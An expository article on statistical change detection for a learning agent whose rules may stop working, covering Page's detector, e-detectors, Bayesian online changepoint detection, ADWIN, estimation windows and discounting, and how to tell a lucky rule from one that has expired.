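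The project's *Detailed Analysis* attributes the falls in score to overfitting and notes that the detector that fell from second to tenth used 339 statistics. But the contest's runner-up started with far more, so a large number of inputs can't be the whole explanation. The published scores are consistent with datasets of only about 100 series each, roughly 30 of them with breaks. At that size, the standard error of an AUC is about 6 points, so the leader's fall of 14 points is about 1.7 standard errors of the difference. Because the leader was the best of 25 candidates, luck in the selection could explain much of its fall.

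The project's preferred detector ranked third on dataset A and first on dataset B. This is more encouraging, but the project chose the detector with a formula that used its scores on both datasets, so a fair estimate of its accuracy would need a third dataset.

Language models can run this kind of search automatically. In *EvoTS-Agent* (Jiang, Langham-Lopez and colleagues, 2026), a model picks from eight detectors, rewrites the code and keeps a change only if it improves the F1 score on validation data with labeled breaks. F1 combines precision (the share of reported breaks that are real) with recall (the share of real breaks reported). In one example, on changes in the movements of dancing honeybees, the search reached a validation F1 of 0.863, but no run scored above 0.682 on that dataset's test portion. Repeated selection on the validation data probably explains part of the gap, but the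 test data also came from later in the record and may have been harder.

The search still seems to have helped. With GPT-5.4, the average test score was 0.635, compared with 0.570 for the best of the eight detectors with manually chosen settings. One of those eight caught every real change, but 84% of its reports were false. Another was right in 92% of its reports but found only a third of the changes. The first might suit an agent that responds to a report by testing the rule again, while the second would be safer for an agent that deletes the rule.

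## Detecting a change while the agent is acting

While acting, an agent sees one outcome at a time and has to decide after each one whether to keep trusting the rule, without waiting for a complete record. If it needs too little evidence to signal a change, it will keep doubting good rules because of false alarms, which are signals that the environment has changed when it has not. If it demands more evidence, it will have fewer false alarms but a longer detection delay, which is the number of times the agent uses the rule between a real change and the alarm.

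Suppose a rule's success rate may drop from 65% to 50%, and the agent raises an alarm after three failures in a row. It will detect a real drop after 14 uses on average, but it will raise a false alarm about every 34 uses while the rule still works. If it waits for nine failures in a row, false alarms come about once every 19,500 uses, but the average delay grows to 1,022 uses.

Counting streaks wastes most of the record, because a single success resets the count. The first industrial quality-control charts, from the 1920s and 1930s, had a similar weakness. They judged each measurement separately, which made them slow to reveal small changes, according to the survey *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (Halme and Koivunen, 2026).

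### Page's detector

In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page proposed adding up the evidence instead. His detector keeps one number, a counter that starts at zero. After each use, the agent updates it:

new counter = max(0, old counter + ln(P₁ / P₀))

P₁ is the probability of the latest outcome if the rule's success rate has fallen to 50%, and P₀ is its probability if the rule still works 65% of the time. A failure adds ln(0.50/0.35) = 0.357 to the counter, and a success subtracts ln(0.65/0.50) = 0.262. If the result is negative, the agent sets the counter to zero. If the outcomes are success, failure, failure, success and failure, the counter's values are 0, 0.357, 0.713, 0.451 and 0.808.

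The floor at zero keeps earlier successes from delaying the detection of a later fall. Without it, 200 uses at 65% would take the counter to about −9.1 on average, and after a fall to 50%, the agent would need another 194 uses to get back to zero. With the floor, the counter equals the strongest evidence for a fall over all possible start dates, so the agent doesn't have to guess when the change happened.

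The agent raises an alarm when the counter reaches a level b. According to Halme and Koivunen, if nothing has changed, the mean time to a false alarm is at least eᵇ uses. Setting b to ln 1000, about 6.9, therefore keeps that mean at 1,000 uses or more. Starting from zero, the counter reaches this level after 20 failures in a row, or after 100 uses with 54 failures if it never touches the floor on the way.

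### Where the delay comes from

After a fall to 50%, half of the uses add 0.357 and half subtract 0.262, so the counter rises by 0.0472 per use on average. This is the information per use, which statisticians call the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new and old outcome probabilities. To climb to the alarm level, the counter needs about

delay ≈ alarm level / information per use = 6.9 / 0.0472 ≈ 146 uses

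A larger fall is much easier to detect. If the rule's success rate falls to 35% and the agent has set the detector for a fall of that size, each failure adds 0.619 and each success subtracts 0.619. The information per use is 0.186 and the delay is about 37 uses. For a fall to only 60%, the information per use is 0.0054 and the delay is about 1,300 uses. *A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models* (2026) proves a general version of this for changes in an average. Any fixed change can be detected, and the delay grows only with the logarithm of the required time between false alarms, but the delay grows without limit as the change shrinks.

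Because of the logarithm, making false alarms ten times rarer adds only 2.3 to the alarm level, which delays detection of a fall to 50% by about 49 more uses. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, describes his 1971 proof that Page's detector is close to the best possible when false alarms are rare.

The formula is only a rough guide at the levels an agent is likely to use. For the fall to 50%, a closer calculation gives a delay of about 130 uses instead of 146. The guarantee on false alarms is also very loose. At a level of 6.9, the mean time to a false alarm is close to 30,000 uses, far above the guaranteed 1,000. A level of about 3.6 is enough for 1,000, and it cuts the delay to about 60 uses. Halme and Koivunen note that the exact level usually has to come from simulation. An agent should find it this way, using simulated successes and failures,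 because the simulation takes only seconds and without it the agent waits about twice as long as necessary.

*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) applies the same formula to text from a language model, to find the token (a word or part of one) where the model starts to make things up. The formula gives the minimum possible delay only in the limit of very rare false alarms, although the paper presents it as a limit on every detector. The paper estimates that each token after the onset supplies about 3.5 units of information, which is 74 times as much as one use of a rule whose success rate has fallen to 50%. This estimate may be too high because it treats 33 measurements of the model as uncorrelated. Still, an agent that records error messages, partial scores and completion times may detect a change much sooner than one that records only success or failure.

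Page's detector needs the old success rate and a guess at the new one. A wrong guess isn't always serious. A detector set for a fall to 50% finds a fall to 35% in about 49 uses, instead of the 37 it would take with the right guess. But its counter rises on average only when the success rate is below 57.6%. If the rule's success rate falls to 60%, the detector raises an alarm only after an unlucky streak, which takes roughly 1,500 uses. An error in the old rate can be worse, because if luck inflated the estimate, the detector will raise an alarm even though the environment hasn't changed.

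### E-detectors

Page's guarantee assumes that outcomes are independent and that the old success rate stays constant. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) removes both assumptions. It uses e-values, which here must average at most 1 while the rule still succeeds at least 65% of the time.

The agent starts a new e-value at every use, in case the change happened just then, and keeps the sum of them all:

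new total = (old total + 1) × (P₁ / P₀)

The ratio is 1.43 after a failure and 0.77 after a success. Starting from zero, two failures bring the total to 3.47, and a success then lowers it to 3.44. The agent raises the alarm when the total reaches 1,000.

A short proof shows that false alarms are rare. After n uses, the total contains n e-values, each averaging at most 1, so the total averages at most n. Shin and colleagues show that even when the data determine when the agent stops, the average total is at most the average number of uses. The total is at least 1,000 at the alarm, so the average number of uses before a false alarm is at least 1,000.

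For a rule that succeeds exactly 65% of the time, the mean time to a false alarm is close to this guarantee. It lies between 1,000 and 1,430 uses, because the last update can't carry the total above 1,430. After a fall to 50%, the delay is about 70 uses, about half the delay of Page's detector at a level of ln 1000. Shin and colleagues recommend the sum for this reason when the agent can't work out a better level for Page's detector.

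Page's detector and the summing detector perform almost equally well when they have the same false-alarm rate. Halme and Koivunen simulated a change in an average, with every detector set to one false alarm per 1,000 observations. Page's detector had the shortest worst-case delay, but the summing detector was faster when the change came later.

The guarantee also holds if the rule's success rate varies before the change, as long as the rate never drops below 65%, whatever happened on earlier uses. It might be 80% one week and 66% the next. Shin and colleagues demonstrate this with the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team whose form varied a lot. They used a detector that would average at least 1,000 games between false alarms to watch for a rise in the team's average points difference from −1 or worse to +1 or better. It raised the alarm during the 2014–15 season, after the star player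 LeBron James had rejoined the team. They chose a team with a well-known improvement, so the example shows how the method works on messy data but not how often it succeeds.

A streak of failures on one difficult project can still trigger a false alarm from an e-detector, because the success rate during the streak is below 65%.

The average of several e-detectors is also an e-detector, so the agent doesn't have to rely on a single guess at the new success rate. It can run three, set for falls to 60%, 50% and 35%, and raise the alarm when their average reaches 1,000. Compared with running only the best of the three, this requires at most ln 3 ≈ 1.1 more units of evidence, or about 23 more uses for a fall to 50% and 6 more for a fall to 35%. For outcomes such as customer ratings, which have a fixed range but an unknown distribution, *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded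 means* (Ram and Ramdas, 2026) proves that a detector can still reach the shortest possible delay as false alarms become rare.

Some agents have a deadline and would rather limit the chance of any false alarm before it. Raising the alarm threshold from 1,000 to 20,000 keeps that chance below 5% over 1,000 uses, but lengthens the delay from about 70 uses to about 135. *Finite-Horizon Quickest Change Detection Balancing Latency with False Alarm Probability* (2025) proves that some added delay is unavoidable, since the shortest possible delay grows with the logarithm of the time until the deadline. An agent can even limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm, but Shin and colleagues point out that the delay then grows with the time the rule had worked before it failed, so the agent is slowest to give up the rules that worked longest.

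### Watching 100 rules at once

Suppose the agent uses each of 100 rules once a day, and all of them still work. If each rule's detector raises a false alarm once in 1,000 days on average, the agent will get one about every ten days. To reduce the overall rate to one in 1,000 days, each detector must average only one in 100,000 days. This raises the alarm level by ln 100, or about 4.6, from 6.9 to 11.5.

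| Success rate after a fall from 65% | Information per use | Delay when watching one rule | Delay when watching 100 rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 0.186 | 37 uses | 62 uses |
| 50% | 0.0472 | 146 uses | 244 uses |
| 60% | 0.0054 | 1,300 uses | 2,100 uses |

These delays come from the simple formula. Better-chosen alarm levels shorten them all, but watching 100 rules still adds about 98 uses to the delay when a rule falls to 50%.

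Whether the agent should raise the level depends on how much work a false alarm causes. With 100 uses a day, one false alarm in ten days is only one per 1,000 uses. If each alarm only leads to a quick retest, an agent that does 100 times as much work can probably handle 100 times as many retests. If a person has to look into every alarm, the agent should raise the level.

The agent might instead want a guarantee that at most 5% of the rules it reports as changed are false alarms. In *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025) show that no detector with a finite mean time to a false alarm can guarantee this at every moment the agent might choose to stop. Even if no rule ever changes, such a detector will eventually raise an alarm, and everything the agent reports at that point is false. Making false alarms rarer only delays the first one.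 They propose limiting the error divided by the expected length of monitoring, which they call "error over patience". An agent that expects to watch for at most 1,000 days and accepts a 5% share of false reports would set the limit at 0.05/1,000, or 0.00005 per day.

One of their methods makes it easier to detect changes that affect several rules at once. The agent keeps an e-detector for each rule. With 100 rules and a limit of 0.001 per day, a single rule needs a total of 100,000 before the agent reports it. But if k rules all have totals of at least 100,000/k, the agent reports all k. When a software update breaks ten rules, each needs only 10,000, so the agent reports them about 49 days sooner if they have fallen to 50%. In simulations where the dates of the changes were fixed, this method found more of the real changes, and found them sooner, than a version of Page's detector with a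 threshold that adjusted for time.

An agent that only needs to know whether something has changed can add up evidence across rules. If all 100 rules fall to 50% on the same day, together they supply 4.7 units of evidence a day, and the agent can notice within about two days. It still needs roughly the same total number of uses, but it collects them from all the rules at once. Working out which rules have failed takes longer, and a rule the agent has stopped using supplies no evidence.

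### Bayesian online detection

A Bayesian detector outputs the probability that a change has happened, which is easier to act on than a counter. Computing this probability requires the hazard rate, which is the chance of a change at any given use.

In the simplest version, which the mathematician Albert Shiryaev developed in the 1960s, the agent knows the rule's success rates before and after a change. Suppose it thinks there is a 10% chance that a rule has fallen from 65% to 50%, and the hazard rate is 1 in 1,000. Before the next use, it raises the probability to 10.09% to allow for the chance that the rule has just changed. A failure then raises the probability to 13.8%, while a success lowers it to 7.9%. If the agent waits until the probability reaches 95% before raising an alarm, at most 5% of its alarms will be false on average. This limit depends on the hazard rate being right. It is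 compatible with Dandapanthula and Ramdas's result, which covers rules that never change.

Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, drop the requirement to know the success rates. Their method keeps a probability for every possible run length, the number of uses since the last change. After each outcome, the agent takes four steps:

1. Calculate how likely the outcome was under each run length, using only the outcomes since that run began.
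2. Multiply the probability of each run length by that likelihood.
3. Move a share of each probability, equal to the hazard rate, to a new run of length zero. The rest moves to a run one use longer.
4. Rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

Suppose either nothing has changed for 150 uses, with 95 successes, or a change happened 20 uses ago, with 8 successes since. If the agent treats every success rate as equally likely at the start of each run, it can estimate the rate as (successes + 1) / (uses + 2). This gives 63% for the 150-use run and 41% for the 20-use run. A failure is therefore 1.6 times as likely under the 20-use run, so another failure multiplies the odds of the 20-use run against the 150-use run by 1.6.

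With a constant hazard rate, the probability that the run length is exactly zero always equals the hazard rate, because the agent has not yet seen any outcomes from the new run. An agent that waits for this probability to rise will therefore never raise an alarm. It should instead add up the probabilities of all short run lengths, such as those under 50 uses.

The hazard rate works much like an alarm level. *Bayesian Online Change Point Detection for Baseline Shifts* (2022) describes it as the setting that controls the detector's sensitivity. Lowering it from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 raises the evidence needed to detect a change by about 4.6 units. For a fall to 50%, gathering that evidence takes 98 more uses, the same delay that watching 100 rules adds. *Predictive change point detection for heterogeneous data* (2023) adds that very small hazard rates make it hard to predict new data accurately.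 An agent that has seen only one or two changes has little basis for choosing between these values.

Adams and MacKay tested the method on daily returns of the Dow Jones stock index from 1972 to 1975, with a hazard rate of 1 in 250, which assumes about one change per trading year. They marked the Watergate convictions, the oil embargo and President Nixon's resignation on the chart of the results. They didn't count false alarms or measure detection delays, so the example gives little idea of how accurate the method is.

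The method suits an agent that learns value estimates, because the outcomes can be rewards. *Thompson Sampling in Switching Environments with Bayesian Online Change Point Detection* (2013) uses it in an agent that chooses among actions whose rewards switch at a constant rate. Each use takes more computation as the record grows, but the agent can limit this by discarding run lengths with tiny probabilities. A more serious problem is that the method assumes each new success rate is independent of earlier ones, so it can't use old estimates when earlier conditions return.

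### ADWIN

ADWIN (short for adaptive windowing), which the computer scientists Albert Bifet and Ricard Gavaldà published in 2007, needs neither the success rates nor a hazard rate. It keeps a window of recent outcomes that grows while nothing seems to change. After each use, it tries many ways of cutting the window into an older part with n₀ outcomes and a newer part with n₁. If the two averages differ by more than

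√[ ln(4n/δ) / 2m ], where n = n₀ + n₁ and m = 1 / (1/n₀ + 1/n₁)

it discards the oldest outcomes until no such difference remains. The only setting is δ, the chance of a false cut that the agent accepts at each use. To save memory, ADWIN stores totals for blocks of outcomes, with larger blocks further back in time.

ADWIN's formula has to hold for any outcomes between 0 and 1 and for every possible cut, so it needs a lot of evidence. With δ at 0.001, ADWIN needs about 690 uses on each side of the change before a difference of 15 percentage points exceeds the threshold. Even with 5,000 uses before the change, it needs about 400 after it. Page's detector needs 146 at most, because the agent specifies in advance what change to detect. ADWIN is therefore better suited to something the agent does thousands of times, such as calling a tool, than to a rule it uses once a day. It works best when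 the change is large, and about 160 uses on each side are enough to detect a fall to 35%.

### Slow declines and late outcomes

All these methods work best when the change is sudden. Suppose a rule's success rate declines steadily from 65% to 50% over 300 uses. Page's counter tends to fall back toward zero for the first half of the decline, because the success rate is still above 57.6%. The alarm usually comes near the end of the decline or after it.

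The agent should compare a rule's new outcomes with the success rate it measured when it accepted the rule, after correcting that rate for selection luck. This fixed baseline at least ensures that the alarm comes eventually. If the agent keeps updating the baseline from recent uses, the baseline falls along with the rule's success rate, and the difference may never become large enough to trigger the alarm.

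Outcomes that arrive late add to the detection delay. If a sales agent sends ten messages a day and gives customers a week to reply, it will send 70 more messages under an expired rule before it knows the result of the first, so a delay of 146 uses becomes 216.

Late outcomes can also bias the record. A reply may arrive within an hour, but the agent can't count silence as a failure until a week after it sent the message. If it records each result as soon as it can, this week's successes appear next to last week's failures, so the rule will seem to improve when the agent starts sending more messages. To avoid this, the agent should wait until each message's week has passed, then record the results in the order it sent the messages.

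### The 2026 real-time challenge

ADIA Lab's second structural-break contest tested this kind of detection. Each series began with 1,000 to 5,000 values without a break, and then 10 to 1,000 more arrived one at a time. According to CrunchDAO, half of the series had a break in the second part. After each new value, an entrant's program had to update its confidence that a break had already happened. The data included real and synthetic series.

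The organizers scored entries by calculating an AUC at each step, comparing series that had already broken with series that hadn't, and averaging the results. A break is more likely to have happened by step 500 than by step 5, so if a single AUC covered all steps, a program could score well just by raising its confidence over time. Comparing series at the same step prevents this.

The contest closed on October 1, 2026, and CrunchDAO planned to announce the winners at a symposium on October 26–28. The final scores don't appear to be public as of early December.

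Even a method with a high score would not fully solve the agent's problem. Entrants had at least 1,000 values from before any break, while the agent in the running example has 50 uses of each rule. The score also gives more weight to steps with many broken and many unbroken series, so the first few steps, when few series have broken, have little effect on it.

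## How much old evidence to keep after a change

Suppose a rule's success rate changed 20 uses ago, so the agent has 20 outcomes from after the change and 200 from before it. Twenty outcomes give a poor estimate of a success rate. If the change was small, the 200 older outcomes can improve that estimate, even though they come from conditions that no longer hold.

### When old evidence still helps

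Let m be the number of new outcomes, k the number of old ones, s the standard deviation of a single outcome and d the change in the mean. If the agent averages only the new outcomes, its expected squared error is s²/m. If it averages all m + k outcomes, the noise falls to s²/(m + k), but the old outcomes pull the average away from the new mean by kd/(m + k). The expected squared error is then

[kd / (m + k)]² + s² / (m + k)

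Using all the outcomes is better when this is below s²/m, so the squared bias has to be smaller than the noise that the old outcomes remove:

k²d² / (m + k)² < s²/m − s²/(m + k) = s²k / [m(m + k)]

Multiplying both sides by (m + k)²/k² gives

d² < s² × (1/m + 1/k)

For success rates near 50%, s is about 0.5. With m = 20 and k = 200, the limit on d is 0.5 × √0.055 = 0.117, so the old evidence is worth keeping if the success rate changed by less than about 12 percentage points.

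This limit is also the standard error of the difference between the old and new averages. The difference the agent measures will typically be off by about 12 points, so with only 20 new outcomes the agent often can't tell whether the true difference is above or below the limit.

The agent can also keep the old outcomes but count them for less. Pesaran, Pick and Pranovich (2011), in *Optimal Forecasts in the Presence of Structural Breaks*, derive the best weights. After one abrupt change, all the old outcomes should have the same weight, and each should count as this fraction of a new one:

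1 / (1 + kd²/s²)

The table shows the typical error (the square root of the expected squared error) with 20 new and 200 old outcomes.

| Change in success rate | New outcomes only | All outcomes equally | Best weights | New uses that the old record is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 11.2 points | 3.4 points | 3.4 points | 200 |
| 5 points | 11.2 points | 5.7 points | 5.4 points | 67 |
| 10 points | 11.2 points | 9.7 points | 7.7 points | 22 |
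| 15 points | 11.2 points | 14.0 points | 9.0 points | 11 |
| 30 points | 11.2 points | 27.5 points | 10.5 points | 3 |

The old record is never worth more than s²/d² new uses, however long it is, where s² is the variance of a single outcome after the change and d is the change in the success rate. After a fall from 65% to 50%, that limit is about 11 uses, so even a thousand old outcomes would soon stop mattering.

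The best weights depend on d, which the agent doesn't know. If it has seen other rules change, it can replace d² with the average squared size of those changes, because the expected error depends on d only through d².

The calculation assumes the agent knows the date of the change from something other than the outcomes, such as a software update. If an alarm revealed the change, the latest outcomes probably make the fall look worse than it was, because a run of failures set off the alarm. This is another reason not to rely on the latest outcomes alone.

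### Choosing a window when the break is uncertain

An estimation window is the stretch of recent data that a forecaster uses. *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks* (Pesaran and Timmermann, 2006) shows that the best window often starts before the break. The window should include more old data when the break is small, when few observations have arrived since, or when the data became noisier at the break.

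In the next simulations, forecasters had to estimate the date and size of the break. The table covers series of 100 observations with a break 25 observations before the end. It shows how much each method reduced the squared forecast error, compared with weighting all the data equally.

| Method | Small break | Large break |
|---|---|---|
| Use only data after the true break date | 25% | 63% |
| Use only data after the estimated break date | 14% | 60% |
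| Calculate the best window from the estimated date and size | 12% | 57% |
| Estimate the date, then choose a window by cross-validation | 12% | 44% |
| Average the forecasts from windows of every length | 21% | 44% |

Discarding the data from before a break works well when the break is large, because a large break is easy to date. When the break is small and hard to date, averaging over many windows does better because it doesn't require a date. Calculating the best window did slightly worse than discarding all the old data, even when the forecaster knew the true date. In theory it should do better, but the forecaster still had to estimate the size of the break, and errors in that estimate outweighed the gain.

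Pesaran and Timmermann consider dating the break and then cross-validating to be the more robust choice in general, but this method is poorly suited to an agent just after a change. In these simulations, it scored the windows on the last 25 observations, which were all the data since the break, so every window it could choose included some old data.

Pesaran and colleagues found the same difficulty with weights. When the mean shifted by half a standard deviation ten observations before the end of a series of 100, weights calculated from the estimated break gave a squared error 1% higher than equal weights, and using only the data after the estimated break gave an error 3% higher. For success rates, half a standard deviation is a change of 25 points, so a smaller change, such as a fall from 65% to 50%, would be even harder to handle.

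They therefore propose "robust weights", which treat every break date as equally likely and average the weights that each date would imply. If an outcome lies a fraction *a* of the way through the record, its weight is proportional to −ln(1 − *a*). In a record of 100 outcomes, the latest counts almost seven times as much as the middle one. These weights reduced the squared error by 7% in the same simulation. When the shift was two standard deviations, they reduced it by 34%, compared with 74% for weights based on the estimated break.

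The team also forecast economic growth in nine industrial countries from 1994 to 2009. Methods that relied on estimated break dates did poorly, while robust weights and exponential discounting did much better than equal weights.

### Rolling windows and discounting

A rolling window keeps a fixed number of recent outcomes and drops the oldest whenever a new one arrives. Exponential discounting lowers the weight of every earlier outcome by the same factor, γ, after each use:

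new estimate = γ × old estimate + (1 − γ) × latest outcome

The agent needs to store only one number. Because the latest outcome always gets the same weight, the estimate never fully settles. With γ at 0.95, it is as noisy as an average of 39 outcomes, and with γ at 0.98, an average of 99.

The next table gives the typical error after an abrupt fall from 65% to 50%, with 200 outcomes from before the fall.

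| Method | 20 uses after the fall | 200 uses after the fall |
|---|---|---|
| All outcomes equally | 14.0 points | 7.9 points |
| Only outcomes after the fall (date known) | 11.2 points | 3.5 points |
| Rolling window of 40 | 10.9 points | 7.9 points |
| Discounting with γ = 0.95 | 9.6 points | 8.0 points |
| Discounting with γ = 0.98 | 11.2 points | 5.0 points |

Discounting old outcomes works well soon after a change, and the agent doesn't have to know that the change happened. Later it does worse than an average restarted at the change, because it keeps reducing the weight of outcomes that are still valid. An agent that can date an abrupt change should restart the average, perhaps with a little weight on the old record. A rolling window is a compromise for abrupt changes the agent can't date, since it removes old outcomes completely after a fixed number of uses.

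Discounting suits gradual change better. Pesaran and colleagues show that it is the best method when the mean takes a small random step at every observation and the record is long. The right γ then satisfies

(1 − γ) / √γ = typical step / s

For success rates, a γ of 0.98 corresponds to changes of about one percentage point per use. These changes partly cancel, so the net change over 100 uses is about 10 points. In simulations of slow drift over 100 observations, where the best γ was 0.95, discounting with that γ reduced the squared error by 4% compared with weighting all observations equally. Looking for an abrupt break and keeping only the data after it increased the squared error by 10%.

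### Windows that adjust themselves

A fixed window is too long after a change and too short when nothing has changed for a while. Li, Lyu and Wang (2026), in *Adaptive Window Selection for Financial Risk Forecasting*, choose a new window before every forecast, using a stability test:

1. Calculate an estimate from each candidate window.
2. Compare it with the estimate from every shorter window, scoring both on the shorter window's data.
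3. Reject the longer window if its estimate does worse by more than a threshold in any comparison.
4. Use the longest window that passes.

For a success rate, the difference in score is the squared gap between the two rates. The threshold reflects how large a gap chance could easily produce. It comes from a bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the shorter window's outcomes with replacement. Each sample gives a slightly different estimate of the rate, and the threshold is the 90th percentile of the extra error these estimates make on the original outcomes.

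With 20 recent outcomes near 50%, the threshold is a gap of about 20 points. After a fall from 65% to 50%, the full record of 220 uses differs from the last 20 by about 14 points on average, so this comparison rejects the full record only about a quarter of the time. With 100 new outcomes, the rejection rate rises to about two-thirds. The method also makes many overlapping comparisons, and Li and colleagues note that the 90% level applies only to a single comparison.

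The method was tested on forecasts of value at risk, here the loss that a trader should stay below 95% of the time. Each simulated series had 2,000 observations. The table shows the total forecasting loss above that of a perfect forecaster. Huang and Wang's earlier method uses the same stability test but sets its thresholds with a formula instead of a bootstrap.

| Type of change | Bootstrap method | Huang and Wang's method | Last 250 observations | All data |
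|---|---|---|---|---|
| One abrupt shift | 5.0 | 20.4 | 7.8 | 35.4 |
| Smooth cycle | 5.0 | 52.8 | 10.2 | 57.8 |
| Random drift | 5.4 | 24.9 | 4.9 | 26.1 |

The fixed window was slightly better under random drift. The abrupt shift was two standard deviations, so this result is little evidence about small changes. Huang and Wang's method also forecast a mean better than the bootstrap after abrupt shifts. For a single shift, its excess was 14.8, compared with 17.9 for the bootstrap. Their method failed badly when the noise also changed, but this matters less for success rates, so an agent may not need the bootstrap.

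The bootstrap method had the lowest average forecast loss on daily losses of the S&P 500 stock index, with forecasts from the end of 2006 to October 2025. Its forecast loss was 4% lower than the best fixed window's and 7% lower than when using all the data. Huang and Wang's method did better in the 2008 financial crisis and the COVID-19 crash, and a fixed window of 750 days did slightly better during the 2025 tariff turmoil. Both adaptive methods beat every fixed window over the whole period, but the differences are modest and come from a single market history.

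### When old conditions return

All these methods give recent evidence more weight, which can be a mistake when an environment returns to earlier conditions. Suppose a rule succeeds 65% of the time during one holiday season, 50% of the time in the months after it, and 65% again in the current holiday season, with 100 uses in each period. Pesaran and colleagues' formula for two breaks gives outcomes from the first holiday season the same weight as those from the current one, and outcomes from the months in between a tenth of that weight.

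Policymakers also have to decide how much old evidence to keep. Pesaran and Smith (2024), in *High-dimensional forecasting with known knowns and known unknowns*, recount how a parliamentary committee asked the Bank of England's chief economist why the Bank used only the last 30 years of its 300-year history to judge inflation risks. He answered that policy had been different in the earlier periods of high inflation. In February 2022 the Bank had forecast 5.5% inflation for early 2023, but the actual figure was 10.2%. The choice of window may not have caused the error, since other central banks made similar ones. Still, a window that leaves out every period of high inflation contains little information about the next one.

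Bousquet and Warmuth (2002), in *Tracking a Small Set of Experts by Mixing Past Posteriors*, study how an agent can return to an earlier choice without learning it again. The agent follows the advice of many "experts", which could be rules. The best expert changes from one period to the next but always comes from a small pool. Their algorithm stores the weight it gave each expert at every earlier step and mixes a little of these past weights into the current ones.

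*Putting Bayes to sleep* (Adamskiy, Warmuth and Koolen, 2012) compares redistributing some of the agent's trust according to past trust with the usual approach, a weak restart that redistributes it according to initial trust. Suppose an agent with 100 rules redistributes 1% of its trust after each use. If it divides this equally, every rule gets 0.01%. If it divides it according to past trust, a rule that held 90% of the trust for a third of the record gets 0.3%, thirty times as much. When that rule begins to succeed 65% of the time again, it regains trust about 75 uses sooner, provided the agent can see how the rule would have done on every use.

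Recall can also add to an agent's loss. In Bousquet and Warmuth's bound on extra loss, the agent no longer incurs a loss for choosing among all the rules in every period. It incurs a loss once for identifying the pool, then a smaller one each period for choosing within it. But the bound counts twice the loss from not knowing when the periods begin. With a pool of three and 20 periods of 100 uses, this increase outweighs the reduction if there are 100 rules, but not if there are 10,000. An agent that can recognize a period from a calendar or a software version avoids the loss from having to locate it.

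### Deleting, discounting or archiving a lesson

An agent can archive a lesson by taking it out of use but storing it with its record and the conditions under which it held. The table uses the figures from the running example to compare archiving with deleting the lesson or discounting its record.

| Choice | Cost while the lesson doesn't hold | Cost when the old conditions return |
|---|---|---|
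| Delete it | None | The agent may have to repeat its original search, which took 5,000 uses |
| Discount its record (γ = 0.98) | The estimate lags behind the change | After 200 uses in other conditions, the old outcomes have only 2% of the weight, and the estimate needs 34 more uses to recover half the gap |
| Archive it with its conditions | Storage, and checking the conditions before each use | Almost none if the agent recognizes the conditions; otherwise about 24 uses' worth of evidence to choose among three archived rules |

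*Equipping Experts/Bandits with Long-term Memory* (2019) includes an algorithm that works much like an archive. It gives each action a long-term weight and a separate switch that reacts quickly to recent results. When an action stops working, the switch turns it down. While the switch is off, new losses don't change the long-term weight, so the action can return with the long-term weight it had before.

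Koolen and van Erven (2010), in *Freezing and Sleeping*, ask whether experts that learn should learn from all the data or only from the periods when they are in use. For a seasonal rule, learning only from the periods of use is better. If the rule succeeded in 65 of 100 uses during the holidays and 150 of 300 during the rest of the year, its combined success rate is 54%, which is too low for the holidays and too high for the other months.

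An agent can still share evidence across different conditions if that evidence doesn't depend on them. *Combining Forecasts under Structural Breaks Using Graphical LASSO* (Lee and Seregina, 2023) combines professional forecasts of the European economy using weights that differ between regimes, but estimates those weights with data from before and after each break. The combined forecasts were more accurate than a simple average. An agent could similarly keep one record of how often customers reply, and separate records of which messages work in each season.

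Attaching conditions to lessons also creates more chances for a rule to look good by luck. If an agent divides a useless rule's 50 uses evenly among ten conditions, there is a 27% chance that the rule will have a perfect record in at least one of them. Each condition the agent tries therefore counts as another trial, and it is safer to choose conditions the agent had reason to suspect beforehand, such as a season or a software version.

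Deleting a rule is better than archiving it when the old conditions can't return, such as when a company permanently shuts down the service the rule describes. Deletion may also be better when using the rule at the wrong time would do serious harm, because the agent might retrieve an archived rule without checking its conditions. The agent should still include deleted rules in its count of trials.

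## Telling a lucky lesson from an expired one

When a rule's success rate falls, the agent should archive the rule if it once worked and delete it if it never did. The agent can't tell which from the fall alone, because a rule selected for lucky early results can decline just like one that stopped working when the environment changed.

### The inflated baseline

Suppose a rule succeeds in 34 of its first 50 uses and in 25 of the next 50. Its success rate has fallen from 68% to 50%, or by 1.8 standard errors, which is a significant decline on a one-sided test at the 5% level. But 34 is also the typical best score when 100 useless rules, each with a 50% chance of success, are used 50 times each. If an agent picks the best of these rules, uses it 50 more times and compares the two records with this test, it will find a significant decline about 55% of the time, even though nothing has changed.

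Monitoring the rule while it runs has the same problem. If the agent sets Page's detector to flag a fall from 68% to 50%, with an alarm level of ln 1000, the alarm will go off after about 100 uses of a rule whose success rate has always been 50%. In both cases, the agent mistakenly treats 68% as the rule's true success rate.

### A three-way calculation

To do better, the agent also needs to know what share of its candidate rules work and how likely it is that a working rule has since stopped working. Suppose 10% of rules work and succeed 65% of the time, while the rest succeed 50% of the time. Suppose also that a working rule had a 20% chance of breaking after its first 50 uses, which would lower its success rate to 50%.

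As in the e-value test, each success is 1.3 times as likely under a working rule as under a useless one, and each failure is 0.7 times as likely. The first record, with 34 successes and 16 failures, is therefore 1.3³⁴ × 0.7¹⁶ ≈ 24.9 times as likely if the rule works. The odds that it works start at 1 to 9 and rise to 24.9 to 9, a probability of 73%.

After allowing for a possible break, the rule has a 59% chance of working on each of the next 50 uses. The agent should therefore expect about 29 successes, not 34. Getting 25 would be ordinary, since it is less than one standard deviation below 29.

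The next 50 uses produce 25 successes and 25 failures. This result is 1.3²⁵ × 0.7²⁵ ≈ 0.095 times as likely if the rule still works as it is if the rule succeeds half the time. The agent multiplies the entries in each row of this table, then divides each product by the sum of all the products.

| Explanation | Prior probability | Factor for the first 50 uses | Factor for the next 50 uses | Product | Probability after 100 uses |
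|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lucky | 0.90 | 1 | 1 | 0.90 | 57% |
| Expired | 0.02 | 24.9 | 1 | 0.50 | 31% |
| Still valid | 0.08 | 24.9 | 0.095 | 0.19 | 12% |

The agent made no error in concluding after 50 uses that the rule was probably real, and after 100 that it had probably just been lucky. The later record counts against the rule having been real, because a real rule would have produced that record only if the environment had changed.

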